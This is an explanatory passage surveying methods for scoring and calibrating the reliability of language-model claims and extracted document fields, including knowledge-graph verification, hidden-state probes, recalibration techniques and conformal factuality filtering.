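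Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs*, added false triples to their test because a model could otherwise get a high score by always answering "true".

### Looking for evidence instead

Some newer systems search for evidence about a triple instead of reading hidden states. *Schema-Aware Planning with Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (Ma, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes SHARP, in which a language model plans an investigation and then chooses among five tools. Three search a knowledge graph for definitions, neighboring facts and chains of up to three links between two entities, and the other two search Wikipedia and the web. After each result, the model decides whether to search again or give a verdict.

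Ma and colleagues made false triples by replacing entities with others of the same type, then removed any that turned out to be true. They also hid the tested triple and its equivalents from the graph tools. The table shows accuracy with Qwen3-Max, a large model from Alibaba.

| Method | FB15K-237 | Wikidata5M-Ind |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model directly | 76.6% | 74.5% |
| SHARP | 87.1% | 93.6% |
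| SHARP without Wikipedia and the web | 75.7% | 80.5% |
| SHARP without the graph tools | 78.4% | 83.7% |

On FB15K-237, the graph tools alone did no better than asking the model, so the system depends on combining both kinds of evidence. These figures cannot be compared with FLAME's because the triples, swaps and language models all differ.

An advantage of evidence is that a person can inspect it. When Ma and colleagues reviewed 100 correct verdicts, the evidence was relevant in 99 cases and sufficient to justify the verdict in 85. But SHARP needs several searches and model calls per triple, and the researchers recommend it for selected cases or for use with human supervision. A fast probe could help select those cases.

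Using either system on a model's answers would take additional work. The first step could be to extract triples from each answer, as *RefChecker* (2024) does before labeling each triple as supported, contradicted or left open by a reference text. FLAME's descriptions would also require matching each extracted name to the right entry in a graph. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) notes that many earlier graph-based methods assume the entities are already in the graph. If a person or company is missing, FLAME has no neighboring facts from which to write a description, and the probe has to rely on the name alone.

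## Checking fields extracted from documents

A company that processes invoices usually knows in advance which fields it needs, such as the invoice date and the total, so nobody has to decide how to split a text into claims. The checker also has the document and only has to compare each value with it. If a supplier printed the wrong total, the checker should accept that total as printed.

An extracted field can have the wrong value or the wrong location. An extractor may find the right number on the page but misread 1,280 as 1,230. Or it may return the right date while the system highlights an identical date elsewhere on the page, so a reviewer can't confirm that it is the invoice date. P M and colleagues at the company Quantiphi built VERDICT to score each field's value and location separately.

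### How VERDICT scores a field

VERDICT leaves the extractor, Gemini 3 Flash, unchanged. It gives the page and all the extracted values to a second, open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-4B. For each value, that model writes the four coordinates of a box on the page, or "null" if it can't find the value. A small neural network then turns features from the coordinate tokens into two scores, one for the value and one for the box.

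The features fall into four groups. OCR (optical character recognition) is software that reads printed text from an image.

| Feature group | Contents |
|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Six numbers, such as the average and lowest log-probability of the coordinate tokens |
| Hidden states | The average hidden state over the coordinate tokens, at a middle layer and a late one |
| Visual features | The model's encoding of the image inside the box |
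| Outside agreement | How well the OCR text inside the box matches the value, and how many places on the page contain the value |

P M and colleagues compare four configurations. M1 uses only the output probabilities. M2 adds outside agreement, M3 instead adds hidden states and visual features, and M4 uses all four groups.

A value counts as right if it matches the annotated value, ignoring capitalization and spacing, so a correct date in a different format would count as an error. A box counts as right if the area it shares with the annotated box is at least 0.4 of the total area the two boxes cover. For example, two boxes of equal size that share 60% of their area would score 60/140, or 0.43, and pass.

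The researchers trained the network on 75,469 fields from 8,840 documents and tested it on 15,291 fields from other documents in the same two collections. One collection consists of invoices with a fixed set of fields. In the other, the field names come from the page itself, so the network can't rely on memorizing a list of fields. The second model put the box in the right place for 42% of the fields when unmodified ("frozen"), and for 85% after fine-tuning with low-rank adapters on a further 10,500 documents.

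### What internal states add on familiar documents

The table shows results with the frozen model on the same kinds of documents as in training.

| Configuration | Value: AUROC | Value: ECE | Location: AUROC | Location: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (output probabilities) | 0.730 | 0.008 | 0.681 | 0.012 |
| M2 (M1 and outside agreement) | 0.773 | 0.010 | 0.848 | 0.007 |
| M3 (M1 and internal states) | 0.914 | 0.049 | 0.906 | 0.057 |
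| M4 (all features) | 0.914 | 0.039 | 0.918 | 0.053 |

Using internal states greatly improved the ranking of both values and locations. Calibration became somewhat worse, but the average gap was still small, at about 0.05.

The improvement looks large partly because M1 is a weak baseline. Its six numbers measure how confidently the second model wrote the coordinates, which is indirect evidence about a value that Gemini extracted. P M and colleagues did not save Gemini's output probabilities. M3 also uses a much larger network than M1. With the fine-tuned model, M2 reached an AUROC of 0.906 for values without using any internal states, and M4 reached 0.940.

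Other studies have found that the benefit of hidden states depends on the baseline. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) added hidden states to a combination of the signals available from a model's output. This raised AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. In financial question answering, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that a probe beat the best single output signal on one dataset, but a trained combination of output signals beat the probe on another.

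The score for a value does not depend on locating the value on the page. Among the 8,854 fields that the frozen model located wrongly, M3 still had an AUROC of 0.918 for values. The second model receives both the page and the proposed value, so its hidden states can reflect whether the value matches the page even when it outputs the wrong coordinates.

A simpler design would work for checking values alone, though it wouldn't show a reviewer where in the document to look. The researchers asked the same model whether each value was correct, yes or no, and used a classifier on its hidden states. This classifier had an AUROC of 0.929, slightly better than the 0.910 from the hidden states at the coordinate tokens. The model's own yes-or-no answers were right for only 69% of the fields, while accepting every value would have been right for 60%.

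Locations also need a trained score, because a model's confidence in its coordinates is a weak indicator of whether they are right. The average probability of the coordinate tokens, used directly as the score, ranked locations worse than chance in three of VERDICT's six test settings. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection ...*, found the same weakness with photographs, where this probability had an AUROC of 0.612 to 0.665 across six models.

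They addressed this by predicting the box from the hidden state just before the model writes it, and flagging cases where the two disagree. If a reviewer checked a fifth of the answers, adding this signal to a probe raised the share of boxes around the wrong object that they would catch from 51% to 61%. The share of all errors caught barely changed (51.8% to 52.4%), so the signal mainly changed which errors the reviewer would find.

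### What happens on new forms

P M and colleagues then applied the trained network unchanged to two kinds of form that were not in its training data: notices from large shareholders (6,229 fields) and registrations of foreign agents (501 fields). The table shows AUROC, then ECE, with the fine-tuned model.

| Score | Configuration | Familiar documents | Shareholder notices | Agent registrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
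| Value | M1 | 0.793 / 0.012 | 0.531 / 0.155 | 0.699 / 0.446 |
| Value | M2 | 0.906 / 0.017 | 0.614 / 0.111 | 0.769 / 0.341 |
| Value | M3 | 0.924 / 0.036 | 0.591 / 0.195 | 0.814 / 0.360 |
| Value | M4 | 0.940 / 0.031 | 0.611 / 0.193 | 0.783 / 0.354 |
| Location | M1 | 0.759 / 0.008 | 0.644 / 0.181 | 0.714 / 0.160 |
| Location | M2 | 0.797 / 0.014 | 0.778 / 0.170 | 0.765 / 0.142 |
| Location | M3 | 0.861 / 0.029 | 0.598 / 0.236 | 0.697 / 0.236 |
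| Location | M4 | 0.867 / 0.026 | 0.636 / 0.210 | 0.739 / 0.229 |

Internal states had helped with checking locations, but they hurt on both new forms. M3 did worse than M1 there, and M2, which ignores internal states, did best. OCR agreement transfers better because it compares the text in the box with the value in the same way on every form. The frozen model did not show this reversal, but it placed only 2% of its boxes correctly on the notices.

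The scores also stopped working as probabilities. On the shareholder notices, M4 accepted 77% of the locations at a threshold of 0.5, and 68% of those were right. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cut the accepted share to 54% but left precision about the same, at 67%. A user who read 0.9 as a probability would expect at most one error in ten but get about one in three. On the agent registrations, the stricter threshold lowered precision from 84% to 75%. P M and colleagues describe the fine-tuned system's trade-offs on new forms as usable, but users have little control over errors if raising the threshold doesn't reduce them.

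M4's scores were too low for values on the agent registrations. Gemini got 86% of these values right, compared with 60% on familiar documents. At a threshold of 0.5, M4 accepted only 49% of the registration values, although 95% of those it accepted were right. Scores that are too low are safer than scores that are too high, but they leave a person with a lot of unnecessary checking.

Changing the extractor mattered less than changing the type of document. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a less accurate extractor, M4's AUROC for values was 0.956 on familiar documents, 0.692 on the notices and 0.753 on the registrations. When a form had fields of the same type, such as two dates, those fields were harder to check in every setting, and their AUROC for values was 0.050 to 0.133 lower.

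### Displaced rather than destroyed

A probe can fail on new data because the hidden states no longer contain the information it needs, or because the information is there but the probe's weights no longer match it. P M and colleagues argue for the second explanation and describe the signal as "displaced rather than destroyed".

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. The first was high for correct locations on invoices, and the second was high for correct locations on shareholder notices. A probe trained on invoices would put all its weight on the first number, so it would rank locations on the notices no better than chance. A new probe with its weight on the second number would work on the notices.

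To test this, the researchers compressed each feature group to at most 64 numbers and trained two linear classifiers for locations, one on familiar documents and one on the notices. They measured the cosine between the two sets of weights, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows results for the fine-tuned model, with AUROC measured on the notices. No field was in both the training and test data.

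| Features | Cosine | Trained on familiar documents | Trained on notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, middle layer | −0.060 | 0.493 | 0.911 |
| Hidden states, late layer | −0.099 | 0.544 | 0.892 |
| Visual features | 0.176 | 0.395 | 0.872 |
| OCR agreement | 0.897 | 0.797 | 0.799 |

The old weights for hidden states were close to useless on the notices and almost entirely different from the new ones. But the new weights ranked locations well, so the hidden states still contained information about which locations were right. The old and new weights for OCR agreement were similar and worked equally well. AUROC fell to between 0.420 and 0.526 when the labels were shuffled, so the high figures are unlikely to come from a leak between training and test data.

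P M and colleagues note that these measurements don't prove that the change in weights caused the poor results. Part of the recovery may also have another explanation, because every notice has the same 12 fields and the second model may usually find some and miss others. A classifier trained on notices could then do well just by recognizing the field. None of the study's ten configurations uses the field's name alone, so it is unclear how much of the 0.911 could be explained by recognizing the field.

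### Recovery with about 120 labeled fields

To see how many labels a new form requires, P M and colleagues continued training the existing network on a few labeled documents from each new form and tested it on other documents of the same kind. The table shows AUROC.

| Form | Labeled fields | Location | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder notices | 0 | 0.641 | 0.605 |
| Shareholder notices | 117 (10 documents) | 0.905 | 0.799 |
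| Shareholder notices | 4,376 (375 documents) | 0.971 | 0.960 |
| Agent registrations | 0 | 0.675 | 0.841 |
| Agent registrations | 124 (50 documents) | 0.829 | 0.745 |
| Agent registrations | 358 (140 documents) | 0.871 | 0.769 |

For locations, training on about 120 labeled fields gave roughly 80% of the improvement from training on all the labeled fields. Starting from the existing network also helped, since a new one trained on the same 117 and 124 fields reached only 0.841 and 0.771.

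However, the AUROC for values on the agent registrations fell, and even 358 labeled fields did not restore it. One likely reason is that so few of these values were wrong. At an error rate of 14%, 124 fields would contain about 17 errors, which is very few for a large network to learn from. A team that relabels a new form should therefore test both scores and keep the old network for values if it works better.

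These results also measure only ranking, because the researchers do not report ECE for the retrained networks. In a separate test, they rescaled the original scores with one number fitted on 100 labeled fields. ECE fell in all eight cases but was still between 0.069 and 0.354.

### A good result from an unusable system

M4 had the study's best location scores, an AUROC of 0.980 and an ECE of 0.006, with the frozen model on the shareholder notices. This was the least useful setting, because only 117 of 6,229 boxes (1.9%) were in the right place.

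A program that gave every box a score of 0.019 would have an ECE of about zero without separating right boxes from wrong ones. The AUROC of 0.980 does reflect skill at ranking, but most of that skill comes from the OCR check, since M2 reached 0.974. Even at 0.980, the average right box had about 2% of the 6,112 wrong boxes ranked above it, or 122, which is more than the total number of right boxes.

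At a threshold of 0.5, M4 accepted 1% of the fields, or about 60, and 64% of those were right, so a reviewer would get about 40 correct locations from more than 6,000 fields. With the fine-tuned model, the AUROC was only 0.636 and the ECE was 0.210, yet the system accepted about 4,800 locations, of which about 3,300 were right. It still makes far too many errors to run without review, but it would save a reviewer much more searching.

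### Probing a model that reads or extracts the value

MacDonald, Khosravi and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Confidence to Enhance Trust in AI Document Entity Extraction*, probed a model asked to criticize an extraction. They gave Gemma 3 4B a résumé and a job title, with a prompt ending in "Correct = ?", and trained decision trees on the hidden states of the last tokens. The method is meant to let an extractor check its own work, but in the experiment the researchers supplied the titles. The wrong titles either did not appear in the résumé or were empty values.

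In about 85% of the 110,000 résumé-title pairs, the title was wrong. On the test pairs, a probe on the last token's hidden state identified correct titles with an F1 of 0.892, compared with 0.279 for a probe on hidden states averaged over the whole prompt. The model's own "True" or "False" answers had an F1 of 0.275, because it answered "True" for most of the wrong titles.

MacDonald and colleagues then simulated a more realistic error rate of 5%. The best probe, which averages the last three tokens, had an F1 of 0.975, barely above the 0.974 that accepting every title would give (95% precision and 100% recall). The model's own answers had an F1 of 0.951 while catching only 13% of the errors. The probe's advantage was in finding errors, since it caught 99% of the wrong titles and rejected only 5% of the correct ones. However, the wrong titles were easy to detect, and the researchers did not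 test confusions between similar items on the same page, such as two dates. They also did not report AUROC or ECE.

When the extractor has open weights, a probe can read its hidden states directly. *Relational Deep Dive* (Chao, Guan and colleagues, 2025) uses a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to fill database tables from text and probes the tokens of each extracted value. The system trains a small network for each layer and treats disagreement between these networks as a further sign of error. It trains new classifiers for each query on about 50 labeled entries and uses another 150 entries to set the rule for flagging values. A person then corrects the flagged values.

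On documents that GPT-5 wrote from database rows, accuracy after correction rose from 93.8% to 99.3%, so the system caught about 89% of the errors. It also flagged 3.8% of the correct values. The target in this setting was to catch at least 85% of errors, and raising it to 99% required a person to review 31% of the data. These targets hold only if new values resemble the labeled ones. Chao and colleagues avoid the shift that affected VERDICT by collecting labels for each query, but every query then needs 200 labels.

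### Checking fields without internal states

*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) describes ExtractConf, an auxiliary classifier that needs no hidden states. GPT-4o reads each document twice, once to fill in every field on a list and once to list the values that stand out on the page. The first reading tends to invent values for missing fields, and the second tends to overlook inconspicuous ones, so disagreement between them suggests an error. A set of decision trees combines 40 features, including this disagreement, output probabilities, OCR confidence, image sharpness and the distance between the places where the two readings found the value.

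On 267 invoice fields, ExtractConf had an AUROC of 0.928, compared with 0.705 for GPT-4o's average log-probability and 0.744 for agreement among five samples. OCR features alone reached 0.896. A checker can therefore rank extracted values well without access to a model's internal states. The invoices come from one of the collections VERDICT was trained on, but the test fields and extractors differ, so the results don't show whether ExtractConf or VERDICT is better.

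ExtractConf's original scores were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.199. Recalibration on separate labeled data reduced it to 0.034. On receipts, a document type not in the training data, AUROC was 0.858, and ECE fell from 0.237 to 0.025 after recalibration. This recalibration used labels from the receipts, although Kumar calls the transfer "zero-shot".

Kumar reports that 99.1% of the accepted values are correct when the system accepts 80% of the fields. This can't be right, because only about 73% of all the values were correct. Even with a perfect ranking, at most 92% of the accepted values would be correct at that coverage.

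*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Singapore bank OCBC, adds a check on position. The system finds earlier documents with a similar layout and measures whether a value sits where that field usually appears. It combines this with image quality, OCR, rules such as "net plus tax equals total", and agreement with a second model. Its AUROC was 0.91 to 0.997 on three datasets, compared with 0.55 to 0.74 for the extractors' stated confidence.

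Jin and colleagues used labeled fields to set the threshold so that at most 10% of the accepted values would be wrong. Under that limit, their system accepted 49% of the fields on real invoices, 71% on advertising orders and 72% on synthetic invoices. With a limit of 5%, which is still high for payments, it accepted 28% of the fields on real invoices. The position check is weakest on unfamiliar layouts. Jin and colleagues expect the system to send most values from such documents to a person, whose corrections can then serve as labels for the new layout.

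## Why the scores are hard to calibrate

Training gives a linear probe some calibration automatically. If the penalty on the weights leaves out the constant b, minimizing the logistic loss makes the average score equal the share of true claims in the training data. Calibration problems usually start when someone applies the probe to claims outside that data, because the scores can still rank those claims well but no longer be accurate as probabilities.

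### Measuring calibration

With claims grouped by similar scores, the formula for expected calibration error (ECE) is:

ECE = sum over groups of (claims in group / all claims) × |average score − share true|

The Brier score, the average of (score − outcome)², needs no groups. Lower is better for both measures.

The table shows invented scores for ten claims, five of them true. Probes A and B rank the claims identically, and the last column gives every claim the same score.

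| | True claims | Probe A | Probe B | Always 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for claims 1–5 | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Score for claims 6–10 | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| AUROC | | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| ECE | | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Brier score | | 0.16 | 0.245 | 0.25 |

Probe B's scores are too high by 0.10 in one group and 0.40 in the other, which average to an ECE of 0.25. The constant score has a perfect ECE but is useless for finding errors. Similarly, the document checker reached an ECE of 0.006 when only 1.9% of its boxes were in the right place.

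The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to separate true claims from false ones. Probe B's score is 0.085 higher than probe A's, which is the average of probe B's squared gaps (0.01 and 0.16). The remaining 0.16 of probe B's score would persist even with perfect calibration, because each group mixes true and false claims.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found a real pair of scores like A and B. They trained a probe to predict whether an 8-billion-parameter model's forecasts of news events would be correct, and compared its scores with the model's stated confidence. Both had an AUROC of about 0.76, but the ECE was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated confidence. When the model stated about 93% confidence, its forecasts were right only 70% of the time. Both scores apply to whole forecasts rather than extracted claims.

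*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) had already reported this advantage of probes. It compared linear probes on two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with the probabilities the models gave to possible answers. The probes were more accurate in all six comparisons, by 0.7 to 20.6 percentage points. In many cases, this was because the model was confident in a wrong answer while the probe was unsure. Cases where both were confident and only the probe was right were common on only one of the three datasets.

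The comparison favored the probes because they had been trained on labeled examples from each dataset and the models had not. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on such examples, its answers were 6.9 and 4.0 points more accurate than the probe's on two datasets and 1.7 points less accurate on the third. Some of the probes' advantage therefore probably came from training on labeled examples.

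### What rescaling can and cannot repair

Recalibration adjusts the probe's scores using labeled claims held out from training. Three methods are common. In the formulas, z is the probe's total before the sigmoid function.

**Platt scaling** computes sigmoid(a·z + c) and chooses a and c to minimize the logistic loss on the labeled claims. With a = 1.55 and c = −2.01, it would turn probe B's scores of 0.90 and 0.60 into probe A's scores of 0.80 and 0.20.

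**Temperature scaling** computes sigmoid(z/T) and fits only T. A T above 1 pulls every score toward 0.5, which helps when a probe is too confident in both directions. Temperature scaling can't move a score across 0.5, so it can't turn probe B's 0.60 into 0.20.

**Isotonic regression** assumes no particular curve. It sorts the claims by score and fits steps that never go down, averaging neighbors wherever the labels are out of order. If five claims in ascending order of score have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, their new scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The scores of exactly 0 and 1 are overconfident with so few claims. The method generally needs more labels than the other two.

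None of these methods can move a true claim above a false one that originally scored higher. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive a keep the claims in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. Isotonic regression can create ties, which may change AUROC slightly. An editor who publishes the top-scoring 40% of claims would publish the same claims after Platt scaling. For the same reason, the rejection curve that Han and colleagues used as evidence of calibration would not change.

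*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how well Platt scaling calibrates probe scores. The probes use Qwen3.5-9B's internal state at a middle layer, on the last token of an answer, to predict whether the whole answer is correct. The table compares them with two signals that require only the model's output.

| Signal | ECE, before → after | Brier score, before → after |
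|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.141 → 0.072 | 0.198 → 0.184 |
| Small neural network probe | 0.125 → 0.039 | 0.202 → 0.196 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.130 → 0.037 | 0.222 → 0.197 |
| Stated confidence | 0.221 → 0.020 | 0.235 → 0.198 |

After rescaling, the linear probe has the worst ECE in the table and the best Brier score. It probably separates right answers from wrong ones better than the other signals do, and ECE does not measure that separation. The Brier scores improved much less than the ECEs because rescaling removes only the part of the Brier score that comes from miscalibration.

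Shi and colleagues wanted to use confidence to decide when to trust a model's answer and when to trust a group of people. Choosing the correct source whenever either was right would raise accuracy from 65.3% for the model alone to 78.0%. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, rescaling and human group. Even with the best selection rule for each, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than if they had always used the more accurate source. Better calibration didn't help enough because the scores still did not identify which answers were wrong.

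### When the share of true claims changes

Suppose a probe is well calibrated on data where half of the claims are true, and it gives a new claim a score of 0.8. If the share of true claims is different in the new data, the corrected score comes from this formula:

new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds)

Odds are p/(1 − p), so a score of 0.8 has odds of 4 and a base rate of 50% has odds of 1. If 90% of the new claims are true, the base odds are 9, the new odds are 4 × 9 = 36, and the corrected score is 36/37, or about 0.97. If only 10% are true, the new odds are 4/9, and the corrected score is about 0.31. A claim that the probe scores at 0.8 can therefore be almost certainly true or probably false, depending on the base rate.

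For a linear probe, the correction only changes the constant b. Changing the base rate from 50% to 90% adds the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.20, to every total before the sigmoid function. Srey and colleagues' correction with prior odds works the same way.

The formula assumes that only the mix of true and false claims has changed, and that each kind still produces the same distribution of hidden states. This may be roughly right if a checker sees more questions of a kind that the generator usually gets wrong. It is less plausible when a better generator replaces an old one, because the errors that disappear are likely to be the obvious ones, and the probe may have more trouble telling the remaining errors from true claims.

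The user also has to estimate the new base rate. If 10 of 100 randomly chosen claims turn out to be true, the estimate is 10%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The corrected score would be 0.23 at a base rate of 7% and 0.37 at 13%.

A low error rate causes a related problem for anyone who acts on warnings. For example, a probe might check 1,000 claims, of which 5% are false, and catch 70% of the false claims while wrongly flagging 10% of the true ones. These rates are close to what Obeso and colleagues measured for entities in long answers.

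| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| True claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 130 flags, or about 27%, are right, so a reader who treats a flag as proof of an error would usually be wrong. For half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 3.7%. The flags still have some value, since checking the flagged 13% of claims would find 70% of the errors, and only 1.7% of the unflagged claims are false.

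### New topics and new models

A change of topic can affect the scores in ways that correcting for the base rate would not fix. Sarfati and colleagues tested their forecasting probe on questions from two news sources absent from its training data. ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.064 on sports questions and to 0.140 on questions based on Al Jazeera's reporting. The model's stated confidence had a higher ECE on both, at 0.089 and 0.178.

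They also trained separate probes for mathematics and tested them on competition problems from outside the training set. On an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe had an ECE of 0.083, compared with 0.270 for the best-calibrated alternative. On a version of the model trained to make its stated confidence accurate, the probe ranked answers better than the best alternative, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865. But its ECE was 0.143, compared with 0.125 for the model's stated confidence after isotonic regression. The best method can therefore depend on whether the user needs a ranking or a probability.

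Calibration also depends on the probe's design. On the forecasting model, probes that learn how much weight to give each token ranked forecasts well but were persistently overconfident. The researchers preferred a probe that summarizes how the numbers in the hidden states vary together across tokens. It ranked forecasts about as well and was much better calibrated.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, suggest why scores go wrong on unfamiliar topics. They trained ten fairly small models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. Each model has low-rank adapters and a linear probe on its hidden states. The training target is the probability the original model gives to the correct option.

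They then compared the trained scores with accuracy and with consistency, which measures how strongly a model favors one option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the option probabilities / log of the number of options)

If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is about 0.88. When the favored option is wrong, its accuracy on that question is only 0.01.

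The trained scores followed accuracy on questions close to the training data and consistency on more distant ones. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on arithmetic and tested on a similar but new type of arithmetic problem, the scores had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. In the medical dataset, where the test questions came from different specialties than the training questions, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The scores of models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency on science or medical questions.

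As a result, the scores were far too high on errors that a model makes consistently. In the medical test, Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing. Its actual accuracy on many questions was close to zero because it kept choosing the same wrong option. Lowering every score would not solve this, because the model's answers are just as consistent on questions it reliably gets right.

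When the probe was moved to the middle of the network, its scores stayed linked to consistency but lost most of their link to accuracy, so the signal does not come only from the output layer. Yax and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions and predictions made before the model answered. A probe that reads a finished claim has more information, so the effect could be smaller for extracted claims.

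The most direct remedy is to label examples from the new topic, but using them to rescale the old scores may not be enough. P M and colleagues had to retrain the network with about 120 labeled fields to fix the problem.

### Wrong labels and missing claims

Calibration tests compare scores with labels, and the labels may be wrong. Suppose 80 of every 100 claims that get the same score are true, and the verifier rejects 10% of true claims and accepts 5% of false ones. It will mark 72 true claims and one false claim as supported. A probe trained on these labels should give such claims a score of 0.73. If the same verifier labels the test data, the ECE will look perfect, even though the score is 0.07 too low.

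Some claims have no clear label. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, found extensive errors in labels that crowd workers had made for earlier studies, so they labeled their own data as factual, subjective, unverifiable or false. They accepted subjective claims and rejected unverifiable ones. In a hypothetical set with 70 factual claims and 10 of each other kind, that rule gives a base rate of 80%. Rejecting only the false claims would give 90%, and excluding subjective and unverifiable claims from the set would give 87.5%. The meaning of a probe's probability therefore depends on which rule its designer chose.

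The extractor also affects calibration because it determines which claims the probe scores. Splitting the same answer differently can change the base rate, as in the example about Marie Curie's prize. An extractor that drops ambiguous sentences may remove a disproportionate number of errors, and scores calibrated on the remaining claims would then be too high for an extractor that keeps such sentences. A team that replaces its extractor should therefore recalibrate, even if the generator and probe stay the same.

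Human review can create a similar gap. Jin and colleagues expect reviewers' corrections to serve as new labels, but reviewers mainly see values the system did not accept. Someone also has to check a random sample of accepted values to find out how many wrong values get high scores.

### Claims that are right or wrong together

Errors tend to cluster within answers, which makes it hard to turn scores for single claims into a score for the whole answer. If an answer has 20 claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, if the errors are independent. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 0%, if every answer has exactly one error, to 95%, if all the errors fall in the same 5% of answers.

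Clusters also make calibration measurements less certain. Han and colleagues used 30 biographies for testing. If errors within each biography had a correlation of just 0.1, the 2,138 claims from their largest model would be about as informative as 270 independent ones. Sarfati and colleagues allow for this when they compute margins of error, by drawing random samples of questions and keeping all of the model's answers to each question together.

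### Good averages and bad groups

Suppose a probe gives every claim a score of 0.8, and 95% of the claims about sport are true but only 65% of those about law. With equal numbers of each, 80% of all the claims are true, so the overall ECE is 0, but the ECE within each subject is 0.15. Rescaling the score can't fix this, because a score of 0.8 would need to go up for sport and down for law.

Shi and colleagues found this pattern in confidence signals from the outputs of three models. After they fitted the rescaling on several datasets together, ECE was between 0.04 and 0.09 on the combined test data but still between 0.14 and 0.18 within single datasets. A company that checks only contracts would see the larger error. The researchers did not report the same comparison for their probes, so the probes' figures of 0.072 and 0.039 may also understate the error within single datasets.

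The obvious remedy is to calibrate each group separately. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) applies this idea to the scores of individual claims, including claims that belong to several groups. But each group needs enough labels, and a designer has to know in advance which groups matter.

### Conformal factuality

Mohri and Hashimoto avoid the need for calibrated scores. Their method, conformal factuality, deletes low-scoring claims from an answer so that everything left is true with a chosen probability, such as 80%. It works as follows:

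1. Collect answers to n questions, extract the claims, and have people label all of them.
2. For each answer, find its safe threshold, which is the score of its highest-scoring false claim. Keeping only claims above that score leaves no errors.
3. Sort the n safe thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate that the user will tolerate.
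4. In each new answer, delete every claim that does not score above this threshold, and have a language model merge the rest into a text.

Suppose nine labeled answers have safe thresholds of 0.10, 0.22, 0.31, 0.40, 0.52, 0.58, 0.66, 0.73 and 0.91, and α is 0.2. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the program uses the eighth-lowest threshold, 0.73. If a new question is of the same kind as the other nine, the unknown safe threshold of its answer is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions among them. In eight of the ten, it is no higher than 0.73, and the filter removes every error.

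The probability that all remaining claims are true is at least 1 − α. This holds for any scores, including a probe's or even random ones, but with random scores the program would have to delete far more true claims.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the labeled questions and the new one are equally likely to appear in any order. Random draws from the same set of questions meet this condition. The guarantee holds only on average over questions, so the share of filtered answers without errors may fall below 80% for some subjects. Even on average, with α at 0.2, one filtered answer in five may still contain an error.

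Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. They scored each claim mainly by how often it appeared in five other answers to the same question. About a quarter of the original biographies were free of errors. Filtering the claims raised this to about 80% and kept around half of them. On both search questions and mathematics, filtering raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 points. It removed roughly a quarter of the claims from the search answers and a tenth from the mathematics answers.

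The share of error-free answers closely matched the target when averaged over 1,000 random splits of the data. Each split used only 25 questions to set the threshold, and the share varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 points. A team with so few labels could aim for 80% error-free answers and get 71%.

Requiring every claim to be true is strict for long texts. *IntroConformal* (2026), which checks claims about images, instead limits the expected share of unsupported claims among those it keeps. An answer with one error in 20 claims would fail under conformal factuality but be consistent with a 5% limit on the expected share.

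### Where the guarantee breaks down

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method on models that receive reference texts along with each question. They broke the exchangeability assumption by setting the threshold with claims written by GPT-4 and applying it to answers from a smaller Qwen model. The share of error-free answers could then fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was largest in mathematics. Some scoring methods still met the target, but they deleted many more true claims and did not meet it consistently with other models.

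Another test replaced 10% to 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones, and the share of error-free answers fell sharply below the target. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the calibration data brought the share back up, but also made the threshold so strict that many more answers ended up empty.

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success under the guarantee. A system can therefore meet a 95% target by deleting most of what the model wrote. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting how many answers still contain claims and whether those claims are enough to answer the question.

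Deleting claims one by one can also damage an argument. If a solution contains "x = 3" and "therefore x + 2 = 5", a filter might remove the first step and keep the second. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this by requiring the remaining claims to make sense together. It represents the solution as a graph of which claims depend on which, and filters the graph instead of a list. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that the theory assumes the true dependencies are known, and in practice they may not be.

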